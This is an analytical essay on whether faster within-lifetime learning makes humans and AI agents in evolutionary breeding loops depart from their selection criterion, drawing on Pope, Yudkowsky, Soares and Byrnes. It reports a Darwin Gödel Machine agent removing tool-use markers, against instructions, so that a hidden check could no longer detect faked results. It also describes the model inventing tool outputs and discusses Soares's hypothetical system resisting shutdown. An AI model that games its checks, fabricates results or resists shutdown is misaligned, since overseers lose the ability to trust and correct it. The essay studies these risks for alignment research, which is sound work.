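# Does Faster Learning Within a Lifetime Predict Departure from Evolutionary Fitness? The Human Case and Artificial Agents

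## Two learning loops and what it means to depart from fitness

Natural selection favours traits that help individuals pass on copies of their genes. Humans are a product of that process, yet many now behave in ways that seem to leave fewer copies than they could. Contraception is the standard example. It lets people satisfy their desire for sex, which selection presumably favoured because it led to children, without having children. One explanation is that behaviour can change faster than genes. A person can learn to use contraception in an afternoon and a society can adopt it within decades, while a genetic change needs many generations to spread.

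Some AI systems have a similar two-speed structure: a slow process breeds and selects agents, and each agent learns quickly while it works. Would such agents also move away from what their selection process rewards, and could they do so within a single generation, before selection has acted on them? The contraception example needs care before it can support an answer, because using contraception is not in itself an evolutionary loss. A couple who use it to delay their first child may end up with as many children as they would have had anyway. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) are similarly cautious in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. They offer the decision not to have children as only a "possible example" of humans doing badly by evolution's standard, and they do not expect their comparison of evolution with machine learning to survive close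 scrutiny.

### The two loops

The *outer loop* is the slow process that varies and selects whole learners, such as natural selection or an algorithm that breeds AI agents. The *inner loop* is the fast learning within one learner between two steps of the outer loop. For example, a child learns which berries are bitter, or a language model tries a different command after two failed ones appear in its input. The second example is called *in-context learning*. The model's behaviour changes in response to its input, while its weights, the numerical parameters that training produced, stay the same.

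A *generation* is the interval between two selection steps of the outer loop. In an artificial loop, the boundary can be sharp because the algorithm stops, scores the agents and chooses among them, perhaps once an hour. Human births and deaths overlap, so the usual figure of twenty to thirty years for a generation is an average.

The *speed ratio* is the number of inner-loop learning steps per outer-loop step. It depends heavily on what counts as a step, so it is close to meaningless unless the unit is stated. If a step is one adjustment of the brain's connections, and these happen twice a second, a person takes over a billion steps in twenty years. The same person takes far fewer if a step is a new practice picked up from a neighbour. For an AI agent, a step could be a word read, a task attempted or a note saved.

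The *selection criterion* decides which learners the outer loop keeps. In biology it is *inclusive genetic fitness*, an individual's success in passing on copies of its genes, both through its own offspring and through its effect on relatives. A childless aunt who helps her nieces survive has some inclusive fitness. In an artificial loop the criterion is a score, often the share of test tasks an agent solves, which credits the agent only for its own work. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes a system with a measure closer to the biological one. The Huxley-Gödel Machine, which breeds agents, guides its search with a measure defined over clades, where a clade is an ancestor together with its descendants.

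The *inner target* is what the inner loop moves behaviour towards, such as a reward, a drive or a stated goal. Examples include the pleasure of eating something sweet for a person and an instruction to repair a program for an agent. A *proxy drive* is an inner target that selection favoured because it correlated with fitness in past conditions, as a taste for sugar did. *Fitness divergence* occurs when learned behaviour moves away from what the selection criterion rewards and success on the criterion falls as a result. The fall must come from the learning, so a famine that lowers the birth rate does not count, nor does a server crash that makes an agent lose points.

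Learners also learn from each other, and this *cultural transmission* has three routes. Vertical transmission runs from parent to child, as with a first language. An artificial agent's parent is the agent the algorithm copied to create it, and the copy may come with the parent's stored notes. *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (2026) calls this inheritance Lamarckian, after the old idea that offspring receive the traits their parents acquired in life, and points out that the learned material arrives whole, undiluted by recombination.

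Oblique transmission is learning from unrelated elders, as a class learns from a teacher. *Artificial Generational Intelligence* (Cook, Lu and colleagues, 2024) describes a case that fits reasonably well. Its agents learned by trial and reward in small tasks, such as working out a hidden sequence of digits, and each new agent could watch the best performer of the previous generation. In trial *k* of *K*, counting from zero, the new agent saw the older one at each moment with probability 1 − *k*/(*K* − 1), so it could watch throughout the first trial and not at all in the last.

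Horizontal transmission is the spread of behaviour between peers. Teenagers pick up each other's slang, and agents of the same generation can read each other's messages on a shared board. When generations don't overlap, only horizontal transmission can spread a new behaviour through the population before the next selection step.

### An artificial evolutionary loop

A generic loop for breeding agents has five steps.

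1. The algorithm starts with a population of agents. Each consists of a language model and the code around it, which includes its instructions, its tools and its routine for storing notes.
2. The agents work on tasks for a set period. They learn in context, and they write to *persistent memory*, stored text or data that an agent writes in one task and reads in later ones.
3. The algorithm gives each agent a score for its work.
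4. It selects parents, with better odds for higher scores.
5. It makes varied copies of the parents, either by random changes or by having a language model rewrite parts of them. The copies enter the population and the cycle starts again.

The inner loop runs during the work period. *Evo-Memory* (2025), a benchmark for agents with memory, divides such an agent into four parts: a base model *F*, a retrieval module *R*, a procedure *C* that assembles what the model reads, and a procedure *U* that updates the memory. When a task *x*ₜ arrives, the agent retrieves the relevant entries *R*ₜ = *R*(*M*ₜ, *x*ₜ) from its current memory *M*ₜ and builds the context *C*(*x*ₜ, *R*ₜ). The model answers from that context, and *U* then revises the memory for the next task. This cycle doesn't change *F*, but the agent can still behave quite differently on its hundredth task than on its first.

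The ambition to breed general intelligence in this way comes from older work on artificial life, and Clune (2019) turned it into a research programme in *AI-GAs*. He proposed an "AI-generating algorithm" that would automatically find three things researchers otherwise design by hand: the learner's architecture, its learning algorithm and the environments in which it learns. One reason he gives that this can work is that Darwinian evolution has already produced the human mind. He still rejects the label "evolutionary approach", because other search methods could drive the outer loop equally well.

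In one family of methods that Clune describes, the outer loop changes a network's weights between generations. During the agent's lifetime the weights stay fixed and only the network's internal activity changes. Clune accepts that the outer loop will be slow and wasteful as long as it produces learners that can master a new problem from few examples, so he intends there to be a wide gap in learning speed between the two loops.

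Clune is also a senior author of *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), which presents a working system for coding agents. The system starts with one agent and keeps an archive of its descendants. An agent's chance of becoming a parent rises with its test score and falls with the number of working children it already has. The parent reads the logs of its own evaluation, proposes an improvement and writes it into its own code to produce a child. The child joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code. Unlike in biology, variation is directed, because the parent bases its edits on its own failures. Archived agents also never die, and even low scorers keep some chance of having offspring. The language model stays frozen, and the agents cannot change the rules of selection.

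*Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a successor system in which agents can also rewrite the procedure they use to improve themselves. The model and the scoring stay fixed, as does the method of choosing parents in the main experiments. The agents started from a deliberately simple design and developed persistent memory, among other aids. An outer loop can evidently extend the reach of the learning inside it without anyone planning this.

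Loops differ in what they pass on, and inherited "memory" can mean either the program that organises an agent's memory or the contents stored in it. *Discovering Effective Agent Memory Designs through Program Evolution* (2026) reports an outer loop that evolves the program. Inheriting such a program resembles inheriting a good capacity for recall, while inheriting the contents is more like being born with a grandmother's memories.

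| Loop | What passes to the next generation | What starts afresh |
|---|---|---|
| Natural selection in humans | Genes, and through culture a part of what people learned | Each brain's own learning |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | The agent's code with the parent's edits; the same frozen model | The context of each task |
| Cook and colleagues, learning in context | The same fixed weights; the best elder's behaviour, by observation | The agent's internal state |
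| Cook and colleagues, learning in weights | The elders' behaviour, by observation | The weights, from random values |
| Agents that inherit memory contents | The parent's stored notes | The context of each task |

If a loop erases everything agents learned on the job, any drift in their behaviour has to start over in each generation. If memory contents survive, drift can accumulate across generations even though selection never acted on the model.

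### Departing from the score and departing from the designers' intent

Fitness divergence means doing worse on the selection criterion. An agent in an artificial loop can also fail in a separate way, by departing from what its designers wanted. Discussions of evolution and AI often conflate the two, perhaps because natural selection has no designer and so the human case involves only fitness divergence.

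An experiment with the Darwin Gödel Machine shows how far a score can diverge from the goal it is meant to measure. The language model in its agents sometimes faked tool use by writing out an invented command and result instead of running a test. Zhang and colleagues ran the loop for 150 iterations, with a maximum score of 2.0 for fixing this fault. To catch fakes, their software added markers to the record whenever a tool ran, and a hidden check looked for those markers in the model's own text. One agent scored 1.67 without tampering with the check, in a lineage that tried remedies such as deleting faked tool use from the output. Another scored 2.0 after only two modifications in its lineage by removing the markers, against instructions. The check could then no longer detect fakes, and the model went on inventing results.

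This agent was the best in the run by the selection criterion, so it did not diverge from fitness, even though it completely failed to do what the designers wanted. It also isn't evidence about learning speed, because the trick arose when a parent rewrote its code, not when an agent was learning as it worked. Clune raises the same type of safety worry when he warns that a loop built on ruthless competition might produce violent or deceptive agents because those traits win.

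An agent can also depart from fitness by doing what its designers want. Suppose it notices a security flaw halfway through a task, stops to report it as they would wish, and loses points for the unfinished work. Selection will disfavor the agent, and a loop that efficiently corrects departures from fitness would then work against what its designers want.

The same difficulty arises for single memories. *When Should Agents Remember?* (2026) finds that better performance on the target task is an unreliable reason for keeping a lesson in long-term memory, because many lessons that look useful encode unsafe shortcuts or apply too broadly. An unsafe shortcut may keep raising the score indefinitely, while an overly broad lesson may raise it now but lower it when the tasks change.

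The closest established terms come from Hubinger and colleagues, who call the outer loop's criterion the base objective. If the learner itself searches for actions that score well on some internal standard, that standard is its mesa-objective. Inner alignment means closing the gap between these two objectives, and outer alignment means closing the gap between the base objective and what the programmers intended. Both terms compare objectives, whereas fitness divergence concerns results. An agent that learned to head for red things in mazes where every door was red has the wrong objective, but it scores perfectly until it meets a blue door. Fitness divergence can also result from a bad habit in a learner that has no explicit objective.

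### The speed argument and its rivals

With these terms in place, the explanation from speed and its extension to AI can be set out as four premises and inferences.

1. In humans, learning and culture changed behaviour much faster than natural selection changed genes.
2. Therefore human behaviour moved away from what promotes inclusive genetic fitness, and selection was too slow to bring it back.
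3. AI agents that learn in context, keep memories and learn from one another may change just as fast relative to the loop that selects them.
4. Therefore they too will move away from their selection criterion, possibly within a single generation.

Fast learning alone does not produce a departure from fitness. If a learner's inner target matched the selection criterion, faster learning would help it do better on that criterion, so the argument also needs a premise about what the learner is aiming for. The phrase "within a single generation" complicates the argument too, because no selection has yet occurred in that interval for learning to outpace. The important quantity is how much an agent can change before it is first scored. Unlike natural selection, designers have some control over this, because they can score agents more often, wipe their memories or intervene while they work.

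The speed argument also differs from the *sharp left turn*, although both draw on human history. In *A central AI alignment problem*, Soares (2022) predicted that AI systems will at some point start to work well in domains far from their training, but that their alignment will not carry over. His prediction concerns a leap in ability and its effect on good behaviour, which an agent could undergo while scoring perfectly. In *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, Byrnes weighs this prediction against the opposite claim, that alignment generalises farther than capabilities do. He traces part of the disagreement to how much autonomy or supervision each side assumes, and ends up mostly pessimistic.

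In three rival accounts of the human case, learning speed is not the explanation. In the first, human drives were never directed at fitness, and a changed environment would have exposed the mismatch however slowly people learned. In the second, culture is another selection process with its own criterion, under which ideas and habits spread whether or not the people who hold them have children. In the third, humans have not departed from fitness at all, because people who have fewer children and provide better for each may leave as many descendants in the long run.

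## The view that a gap in learning speed explains the human case

In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023), Quintin Pope, then a doctoral student at Oregon State University, sets out the speed explanation step by step to argue that AI will not repeat the human case. He agrees that fast learning gave humans a sudden leap in ability, but attributes the leap to a peculiarity of evolution that he thinks AI training lacks.

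In Pope's account, the members of an ordinary animal species learn throughout their lives, but everything they learned dies with them. A lizard that finds the only water in a dry valley, for example, does not pass that knowledge on to its young. Differences in reproductive success slightly shift the genes of the next generation. The human cycle is the same except that adults also pass some of what they know to the next generation through culture. Pope compares this to knowledge distillation, a machine-learning technique in which one model learns from the outputs of another.

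This could produce a sudden leap without a sudden improvement in the brain. Pope supposes that ancestral brains improved smoothly as they grew larger and learned more efficiently. That improvement mattered little while what each individual learned was lost at death. Once some of it could be passed on, learning, which had always been much faster than selection, began to accumulate across generations.

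### The arithmetic

Pope assumes that a brain makes two updates a second and that a generation lasts 20 years. Twenty years is about 630 million seconds, so one person makes roughly 1.2 billion updates while natural selection takes a single step. He then supposes that only one part in 10,000 of what a generation learns enters humanity's lasting stock of knowledge. Dividing 1.2 billion by 10,000 gives 120,000, which he rounds to say that culture advances about 100,000 times faster than genes. In symbols,

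*R* = *u* × *T* × *f* × *q*,

where *u* is the number of brain updates per second, *T* the length of a generation in seconds, *f* the fraction of learning that lasts, and *q* the information gained in one brain update relative to one step of selection.

None of these values was measured. Pope calls two updates a second conservative, and 20 years is at the short end of the usual range. The fraction *f* is an assumption, chosen to show that culture is still faster than evolution even if nearly everything learned is lost. The calculation also implicitly sets *q* to 1. Pope thinks the true value is probably higher, because the brain is probably a better learner than evolution. But it could also be much lower, because a step of selection acts on a whole population and can shift many gene variants at once, while a large share of brain updates goes into things every child learns anew, such as walking.

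The conclusion would still hold if the estimates were off by a large margin. If only one part in a million lasted, culture would still be over 1,000 times faster. With Pope's other values, genes would catch up only if a brain update carried less than a hundred-thousandth of the information in a selection step. But *R* compares rates of gaining information and doesn't measure how many children people have. A society could double its knowledge of metalworking every decade without any change in family size.

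### From a leap in ability to a departure from fitness

Pope attributes the leap in ability to the enormous disparity between the loops, but he attributes the departure from fitness to the existence of two loops with different objectives. In his account, reward circuitry and errors in predicting sensory input together train the brain, and neither refers to inclusive genetic fitness. He takes for granted that there is a "near-total misalignment" between human values and fitness, and regards it as an easily predicted result.

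He also rejects a common description of the human case, in which evolution trained humans in the ancestral environment and modern life is their deployment in a new one. Each person's brain starts learning afresh and keeps learning until death. An ancient forager and a modern office worker are therefore separate training runs of nearly the same system on different experience, and we should expect them to behave differently.

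In this second explanation, the speed gap can explain why selection failed to correct a departure from fitness, but the departure itself still depends on the difference in objectives. Culture changes the experience each generation learns from, while the genes behind the reward circuitry stay almost the same. If the same changes had taken a million years, selection might have adjusted the rewards along the way.

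### Pope's conditions for a repeat in AI

For an AI to go through a sharp left turn by the same mechanism as humans, Pope argues, its developer would have to do three things:

1. deliberately create an obvious inner optimizer whose loss function, the measure of error that its learning reduces, includes no mention of human values;
2. give it about a billion times more optimization power than the outer optimizer;
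3. let it run without supervision, limits or intervention from the outer optimizer.

Pope compares this to fitting a car with landmines for hubcaps. He thinks ordinary training does none of this, because developers put their computing into one large training run rather than spreading it over millions of small learners that they then delete. He doubts that OpenAI used as much computing to tune GPT-4's design as it did for the final training run. Evolution discarded an immense amount of learning that culture could then put to use, and Pope sees no comparable loss in AI development.

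Pope's experimental evidence comes from meta-learning, in which an outer loop trains a system to learn. Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning, for example, searches for starting weights from which an inner loop can adapt quickly to a new task, and it used 10 to 40 times more computing in the inner loop. A later paper, *Rapid Learning or Feature Reuse?*, got about the same performance after removing almost all of that inner computing, or even the entire inner loop. Pope concludes that a gap of several orders of magnitude would be a waste of money. This is reasonable evidence about training methods as of 2023, but it has less bearing on agents that breed in an outer loop and learn while they work, since people may run those agents for the sake of what they learn.

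An obvious objection to these conditions is that an accidental inner optimizer would be no safer than a deliberate one, that an advantage far smaller than a billionfold might be enough, and that weak supervision could fail as badly as none. Pope replies that he was listing what it would take to repeat the human leap by the same mechanism, and that misalignment could still arise in other ways. This reply is fair, but it narrows the claim considerably, because a developer who doesn't meet the conditions avoids only one route to misalignment.

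Pope writes that a training process built like evolution would "necessarily experience a sharp left turn" once its learners could build on their predecessors' progress. He also treats the departure from fitness as a predictable result of the same structure. By his reasoning, a developer who reproduces that structure should expect the same departure that occurred in humans.

Loops that breed agents have two levels of optimization by design, so they resemble the human case more closely than ordinary training does. How closely depends on several conditions, and the developer sets two of them, the speed ratio between the levels and the degree of supervision. Pope also mentions human values, but that condition concerns departure from what designers want. For departure from fitness, the matching condition is that the agent's inner target leaves out the score used to select it. This is less likely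 for an agent instructed to solve the tasks that determine its score than it is for a brain.

Pope suggests that anyone worried about having accidentally built an evolution-style inner optimizer should look for a part of the system that updates its parameters about a billion times more often than the outer optimizer does. Taken literally, this test would miss an agent that learns in context, since that kind of learning doesn't change the agent's parameters.

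Another of Pope's reasons for optimism weakens in a breeding loop. In an undated forum comment, he again dismisses analogies with evolution and stresses that "white-box" optimization gives better control than "black-box" optimization, even to someone who doesn't know how the system works inside. A white-box method can use a system's internal parameters to calculate how to change them, as standard neural-network training does. A black-box method uses only the system's performance. Natural selection is a black-box method, and so is an algorithm that keeps or discards agents according to their scores.

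### AIs that choose their own training data

Pope does not rule out very rapid progress in AI. He says AIs could bring it about by contributing to AI research or by seeking out new training data that gives them useful abilities. He considers the second riskier because it allows "strange feedback loops" that could lead an AI away from values humans can live with. A model's values depend much more on its data than on its architecture, so a model that picks its own data has some influence over its future values.

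He still expects the risk to be manageable, because training a model to act a certain way in some circumstances mainly makes it act similarly in similar circumstances. He finds it harder to predict effects that build up over several rounds, for example when developers train new models on the outputs of older ones. He also expects that an AI can get only so far by refining the data it has, since competence in a new field requires new data from that field.

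In an interview with Filan (2023) for the podcast AXRP, two months after the essay, Pope said that his own research was about this kind of stability, and specifically how an AI that repeatedly curates its own data, runs experiments or refines its own design could avoid accidentally damaging its values. His group was working on a method of holding many conversations with a model before and after further training, then grouping them by content without deciding in advance what to look for. For example, if 80 percent of the conversations in a group that shows a fondness for geese came from the retrained model, the training has probably made the model fonder of geese. The researchers would learn this without having thought to check for it.

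Pope also noted that a person can think about ethics for a while and adopt a completely different moral philosophy with no outward sign. He would not want to copy that feature of the human brain, and he was glad that GPT-4's parameters changed only when developers deliberately trained it on inputs and outputs they could see. Persistent memory removes part of that protection, although developers can at least read an agent's notes.

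Pope remained optimistic overall, and told Filan that alignment generalises much further than capabilities. He said that nobody, including GPT-4, can name the first 20 proteins needed to build molecular nanotechnology, but everyone knows it shouldn't take anyone apart. Filan objected that people also acquire general skills for learning from data, which carry over from one field to the next. Pope agreed, but insisted that each new field still needs its own data. The nanotechnology example shows that judging an outcome can be easier than bringing it about, but not that a system will act on its judgement. The human case gives some reason to doubt that it will, since a biologist may know exactly what would increase her genetic fitness and not want to do it.

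### Whether learning really died with each generation

Many animals pass on more than genes. Young animals imitate their parents, mothers influence their offspring through conditions in the womb, and beavers inherit dams. In two regions of the monkey cortex, about 10 percent of neurons are mirror neurons, which fire both when the monkey performs an action and when it watches another perform it. This suggests that monkeys have considerable capacity for imitation. If inheritance outside the genes is so common, it would be odd for a huge benefit from it to have gone unexploited until humans evolved.

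Pope answers that these channels were already saturated, so they gave each generation the same advantage over what its genes alone would provide. Suppose genes add *g* units of useful information per generation. If the other channels are saturated at *c* units, generation *t* has a total of *gt* + *c*, which grows by only *g* per generation. If culture instead adds *k* new units in every generation and keeps them, the total is (*g* + *k*)*t*, which grows by *g* + *k* per generation. Pope estimates that *k* is about 100,000 times *g*.

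The critic replies that imitation could have carried far more information than it did. Animals may have passed on so little because passing on more was not worth the effort until something else changed. That change could have been symbolic language, which makes every existing way of passing on information more efficient, much as a modem lets an old telephone wire carry far more than voice calls did. On this view, humans needed a particular invention more than they needed a greater capacity to pass on information.

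Growth can also stall because knowledge is lost in copying. If each generation adds *k* units but loses a fraction *d* of what it inherited, the stock stops growing at *k*/*d*. With 100 new units per generation and half the old stock lost each time, it never exceeds 200. A population of quick learners with plenty of channel capacity would then look saturated, even though copying one another modestly more faithfully could let the stock grow much larger. Pope's fraction *f* does not account for this loss, because he applies it only to knowledge that has already become permanent.

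Pope later said he had never meant to explain why humans in particular crossed the threshold. He meant that the leap required a large reserve of unused learning, and he allowed that many other factors mattered too. This makes his account more plausible but less informative, since it no longer identifies what set off the change. A 2025 essay, *A Lens on the Sharp Left Turn*, cites a related point from Jan Kulveit, that there is no agreement on which human innovation was decisive. The candidates include symbolic language, accurate imitation and new social structures.

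Whether cultural change sped up because channel capacity grew or because of a specific invention matters little for explaining the departure from fitness, since both sides accept that culture eventually changed much faster than genes. The question matters more for AI. If channel capacity was the bottleneck, developers could watch for trouble by measuring how much agents pass on to each other. If a specific invention was needed, agents might share messages for a long time with little effect and then change abruptly.

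### How much the human case should change a forecast

Pope's boldest claim is that if we understand the mechanism behind the human leap, and AI development lacks it, we have no reason to mention evolution at all when forecasting AI progress. The natural objection is that we would surely worry less about AI if human civilization had advanced slowly over millions of years and people had consciously devoted themselves to having descendants, so what actually happened must be a reason to worry more.

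Bayes' rule helps to settle this. Let *F* be the hypothesis that general features of optimization produce sudden leaps in many kinds of system, and let *E* be the human leap. Then

odds of *F* after seeing *E* = odds of *F* before × P(*E* | *F*) / P(*E* | not *F*).

Pope thinks evolution's peculiar structure made the human leap nearly certain whether or not *F* is true, which would put the last fraction close to 1 and barely change the odds. He considers the objection's slow, fitness-minded civilization close to impossible. The objection is formally correct that the leap requires some update if *F* makes it even slightly more likely, but the update may be tiny. Someone who starts with 50 percent confidence in *F*, and thinks the leap was certain if *F* is true and 99 percent likely if it is false, ends at about 50.3 percent. If they thought the leap was only 50 percent likely without *F*,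 they would end at about 67 percent.

How much we can learn about AI from evolution therefore depends on how well we can explain the human leap without appealing to general features of optimization. Pope is right that the human case adds little once we know the mechanism, but he is too confident that we know it. The trigger is still in dispute, so 99 percent looks too high.

A similar objection applies to Pope's picture of separate training runs. If behaviour depends heavily on what a fresh learner experiences, new and more capable AIs, trained in new ways on new data, could turn out very differently from today's. Pope finds this criticism puzzling because developers control the training data and conditions. The disagreement is partly about how much control that gives them over how AIs behave. Developers have the least control when agents generate much of their own experience, the case Pope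 himself considers riskier.

Another argument applies the speed gap directly to fitness. Natural selection restrains culture. For example, a monastic order whose members have no children must keep recruiting or disappear. According to this argument, selection kept such practices limited when culture changed slowly, but now they can spread faster than selection removes them. This is the clearest form of the speed explanation. If it is right, departures from fitness should be more common where culture changes faster, which can be tested with population data.

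### Whether AI could get its own boost from culture

Even if the human leap came from culture, AI might still make a comparable one. Models already train on a vast written record, but they may understand much of it only shallowly. Past some threshold of understanding, a model might be able to judge which parts of the record are sound, choose better ways to learn and build one insight on another. The scientific revolution is a possible human precedent, since it came long after culture did. The jump could even be larger than the one early humans made, because so much knowledge has accumulated since then. It might be somewhat more gradual, though, because developers can use today's models to select training data for the next ones, which would spread the gain over several steps.

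A second version of this worry concerns learning during use, where Pope's own mechanism counts against his argument. He argues that AI training retains what is learned, but a language model in use often loses what it learns during a conversation. A user can explain a new idea to it, watch it apply the idea correctly, then open a new conversation and find that the lesson is gone. Learning in context has therefore been much like learning in Pope's pre-cultural animals, which was lost when they died. Persistent memory and shared messages allow some of what a model learns in context to survive. It is unclear how large the resulting gain would be, since much of what a model learns in one conversation may be useless in the next.

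### Optimization slack

*A Lens on the Sharp Left Turn* tries to restate the whole dispute in terms of "optimization slack", the room an inner learning process has before the outer process corrects it. The slack was enormous in human evolution because a brain took trillions of learning steps, by the essay's count, while selection responded only to whether its owner reproduced. The essay borrows an analogy from Byrnes in which an intelligent designer called Ev replaces evolution. Ev sets up humanity's starting conditions and then leaves for 100,000 years, an absence that represents the slack.

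An agent that takes a million steps under constant correction has a high speed ratio but little slack, while one that takes a thousand steps without correction may have more slack. The essay suggests measuring slack by counting the computations a model performs between rewarded actions. It reports no results, but it proposes an experiment that would train one agent with frequent feedback and another with sparse feedback, then compare how well their good behaviour carries over to a new situation.

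The essay uses "slack" somewhat inconsistently. It describes the loss of learning at death as a form of slack and concludes that culture reduced slack between generations. But under the essay's own definition, culture should have increased slack, because it let learning accumulate over many lifetimes without bringing correction any sooner. Culture reduced how much learning was wasted, not how long correction was delayed.

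A comment under the essay argues that slack isn't the real point of disagreement. Optimists such as Pope would concede if they thought AI training had a lot of slack, but they think it has little. Even a small amount would not reassure pessimists such as Soares, because they doubt that people can or will use their opportunities for correction. An agent with the wrong inner target can also do harm with very little slack.

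## The view that human drives were never aimed at fitness, and speed only exposes it

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, both of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), explain humans' departure from evolutionary fitness by what people pursue rather than by how fast they learn. On their account, natural selection favoured proxy drives, such as hunger and sexual desire, that usually led to surviving children in ancestral conditions, but it never gave humans the aim of passing on their genes. People later found ways to satisfy these drives without having children.

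In *A central AI alignment problem*, Soares points out that apes ate because they were hungry and had sex because it felt good. Doing either for the sake of fitness would have taken abstract reasoning they lacked. Pope agrees on this point, arguing in *My objections to “We’re all gonna die with Eliezer Yudkowsky”* that ancestral humans had no concept of inclusive genetic fitness, so evolution could not shape their rewards around it directly. Rewards had to depend on things a brain could already detect, such as sweetness or injury. As long as a desire for sex produced the same behaviour as a desire for descendants, selection could not favour one over the other.

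Modern humans have the concept of fitness, but it has had little effect on what they want. Soares observes that clever people are eager to make their beliefs more accurate but not to stop enjoying good meals and eat only as much as reproduction requires. Byrnes adds, in *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, that people who explicitly wanted to maximise their fitness would bid their life savings for the chance to be a sperm donor. These observations are good evidence that fitness is not the human inner target. They don't show how many children the actual targets lead to, which depends on living conditions.

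### Why abilities carried over and drives did not

In MIRI's *AGI Ruin* (2022), his list of reasons to expect advanced AI to kill everyone, Yudkowsky gives the general version of the argument, which is that capabilities generalize further than alignment. For humans, this means that people's abilities kept working in new conditions while their drives stopped serving fitness.

He attributes the difference to feedback. False beliefs lead to false predictions, and when those fail, people correct the beliefs. A hunter who wrongly thinks that deer come to the river at dawn goes home hungry and tries another time of day. But someone who lives on sweets correctly predicts that they will taste good, and nothing in that experience shows that a taste for sugar has stopped serving fitness.

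Soares compares good thinking to a well that many kinds of training push a learner into, because the same methods of reasoning work almost everywhere. Humans could reach the Moon without generations of selection for rocket engineering. But what the learner uses its abilities for is a "free parameter", and nothing comparable pulls that parameter towards the outer loop's criterion.

Beliefs and drives differ less sharply than this suggests, because selection also corrects drives. If sperm banks lasted for thousands of years, men with an inherited urge to donate would leave more descendants and the urge would spread. A hunter can correct his belief about deer within a week, while correcting a drive takes many generations. The argument from drives therefore also relies on a difference in speed. Pope compares how fast culture and genes accumulate information, while the difference here is in how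 fast beliefs and drives can be corrected.

Soares extends the argument to AI with an imagined company that trains a system in video games. The system follows objectives given in English and lets its operators remove it from a game. When its abilities improve sharply, its skills carry over to the real world, but its willingness to accept shutdown does not, because staying active helps with almost any goal. Soares supports this with reasoning but no experiment. The change would count as fitness divergence only if resisting shutdown also lowered the system's score.

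Pope argues the opposite, that alignment generalizes further, because people can judge outcomes they could not bring about. Byrnes thinks a robust motive to be helpful could guide an AI through many unfamiliar situations, but he doubts whether the motive would survive repeated changes in the AI's ideas and options. No existing system had tested this when he wrote.

### A slow learner in a changed world

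Speed also plays a role in *AGI Ruin*. Yudkowsky notes that humans departed from fitness long after they took up farming, which by his rough count came 40,000 years into a 50,000-year rise of modern humans. The departure came when contraception and many other technologies arrived in a single burst, very fast by the standards of natural selection. People also began to reflect on themselves more, and culture shaped them more. As a result, many of the conditions that had linked human drives to fitness stopped holding at about the same time.

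Speed explains the timing here, but Yudkowsky's claim about drives does not depend on it. He argues separately that training a system hard on an exact measure of success doesn't create an internal aim to pursue that measure. If so, a slow learner should also depart from fitness once its world changes. Suppose people build a rubbish tip in a bear's territory, and the bear takes five summers to learn that it can find sweet food there. If the food harms its health, the bear loses fitness because of what it learned, even though it learned slowly and did not create the new conditions.

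Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, puts more weight on unpredictability. They argue that an observer of early humans could hardly have foreseen a taste for sucralose and ice cream, or the use of birth control, and they draw the same lesson from the peacock's tail. *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, an essay on their argument, quotes them as expecting current methods to lead to a superintelligence with "strange and alien preferences". They allow that a machine could feel joy or marvel at the universe, but only if people carefully built it to. In a comment on that essay, Falk Lieder replies that the human tastes were predictable.

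Lieder is partly right. Anyone who knew that a receptor on the tongue triggers a reward could have predicted that people would like a chemical that activates it. It would have been much harder to predict that someone would invent the chemical and that shops everywhere would sell it. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* objects that Yudkowsky and Soares offer no theory that data could refute. This is a fair objection to a forecast of preferences that nobody can specify in advance. But the narrower claim about proxy drives can be tested, because an experimenter can give a learner a known drive and then change its surroundings.

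### Byrnes's loop

Byrnes agrees with Pope that evolution is a poor model of how developers train AI. He compares the genome to the code that trains a system, and a person's lifetime of learning to the training itself. His version of the argument therefore depends less on natural selection and more on what happens when a learner can keep discovering things without help. He breaks this down into a loop:

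1. Generation: people produce ideas and pass them on.
2. Selection: they keep the ideas that seem true or useful.
3. Accumulation: they build new ideas on the ones they kept.

Natural selection works in a similar way on genetic variants. Byrnes complains that Pope's account of culture focuses on how much humans transmit and neglects selection and accumulation. Without them, a group can copy ideas efficiently and still end up with nonsense.

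People can select ideas by experiment or by what Byrnes calls discernment, a sense of whether an idea is plausible and fits with everything else they know. Mathematicians locked in a building for a month with pens and paper will come out knowing more mathematics without any new data, and their discernment improves with practice. Byrnes therefore rejects Pope's view that an AI's need for new data limits how far it can advance. An AI with good discernment could learn a great deal from published papers that people have analysed badly.

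Byrnes wrote in 2025 that publicly available models did not have the full loop to any significant degree. They could often recognise a bad idea, but outside training they had no lasting way to discard it. An agent with persistent memory can delete a note that proved wrong and build on the rest.

The loop also changes the learner's own circumstances. By inventing ice cream, video games and hormonal contraception, people gave themselves choices their ancestors didn't have, and so changed the conditions in which their drives operated. Their methods of inquiry still worked, because experiments continued to expose false ideas, but no experiment led people to give up the drives that had stopped leading to children.

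### The story of Ev

Byrnes illustrates this with Ev, a demigod who takes evolution's place in his analogy and creates humans 100,000 years ago. She wants each person to come close to maximizing their own fitness, given how everyone else behaves. She gives them a powerful ability to learn and a set of innate drives to guide it. Pain discourages them from injuring themselves, a detector on the tongue rewards them for eating sweet food, especially when they are hungry, and a drive for novelty makes them explore. Ev tests groups of them in Africa as it was then, adjusts the design until they do well, and leaves.

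When she returns in 2025, much of what she finds surprises her. Some people care intensely about the position of Jupiter or the design of a tattoo. Others dislike parts of her design and change them, taking Ozempic to reduce hunger or hormones to prevent pregnancy. People now satisfy their drive to explore indoors, by playing video games with large imaginary landscapes. Byrnes thinks culture tends to produce things that satisfy innate drives more and more directly, although individuals can resist, as he does when he says he doesn't want to take cocaine, however rewarding it might be.

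Ev stands for the programmers of a future AI, and her absence stands for a period when AIs work things out without detailed human oversight. The story fits a loop that breeds agents less well, because a real selection process also acts on the agents at every generation.

Byrnes supposes that Ev has also designed wasps, trees and many other species, and checks on them after 5,000 generations, which he stipulates is too short for them to evolve much. When one of these species surprises her, the cause is usually external, such as a colder climate or the arrival of another species. Occasionally the species has changed its own habitat, for example by digging holes that alter the soil over a long time. Humans changed their own conditions faster and more wildly than any of the other species.

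On this account, speed determines how much conditions change before the outer loop's next correction, so frequent correction can offset fast change, as it does with optimization slack. The harm from that change depends on the drives.

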